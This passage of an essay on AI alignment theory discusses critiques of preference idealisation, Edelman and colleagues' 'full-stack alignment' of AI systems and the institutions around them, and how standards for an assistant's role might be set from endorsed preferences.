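Edelman and colleagues, several of whom developed the moral graph, also doubt that idealising preferences can work without outside standards for what counts as full information. They also object to plain written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to be helpful could give her the answers, refuse so that she learns more, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to her. They want systems to record how a person's values fit together and what justifies them. For example, if someone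 who asks about health cares about vitality and joy, an assistant shouldn't plan for the longest possible life. They admit that most of this is still theory.

They also point out that the organisation running an assistant has its own goals. A platform reduces a user's wish for connection with other people to a count of daily users, then to advertising sales, then to quarterly revenue. Even if developers built an assistant that served only what users would endorse, the company might replace it with one that kept users scrolling. *Full-stack alignment* is their name for changing AI systems and the institutions around them together, so that both serve what people value.

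Even with standards for an assistant's role, we still need to ask what people would endorse, because they disagree about what a good assistant does. Some users want theirs to take their side in every quarrel. The negotiators could set the standard by actual preferences, simply counting such wishes, or by endorsed preferences, asking what users would accept after hearing one another's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour something closer to the second approach. People may well find it easier to agree on how an assistant should behave than on whether a watch is good for its owner.

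But people can also agree on a bad standard. People in Asha's village might decide that a good household assistant reminds wives to eat last. Everyone affected is supposed to have a say, including Asha, but as things stand she would vote for the reminder.
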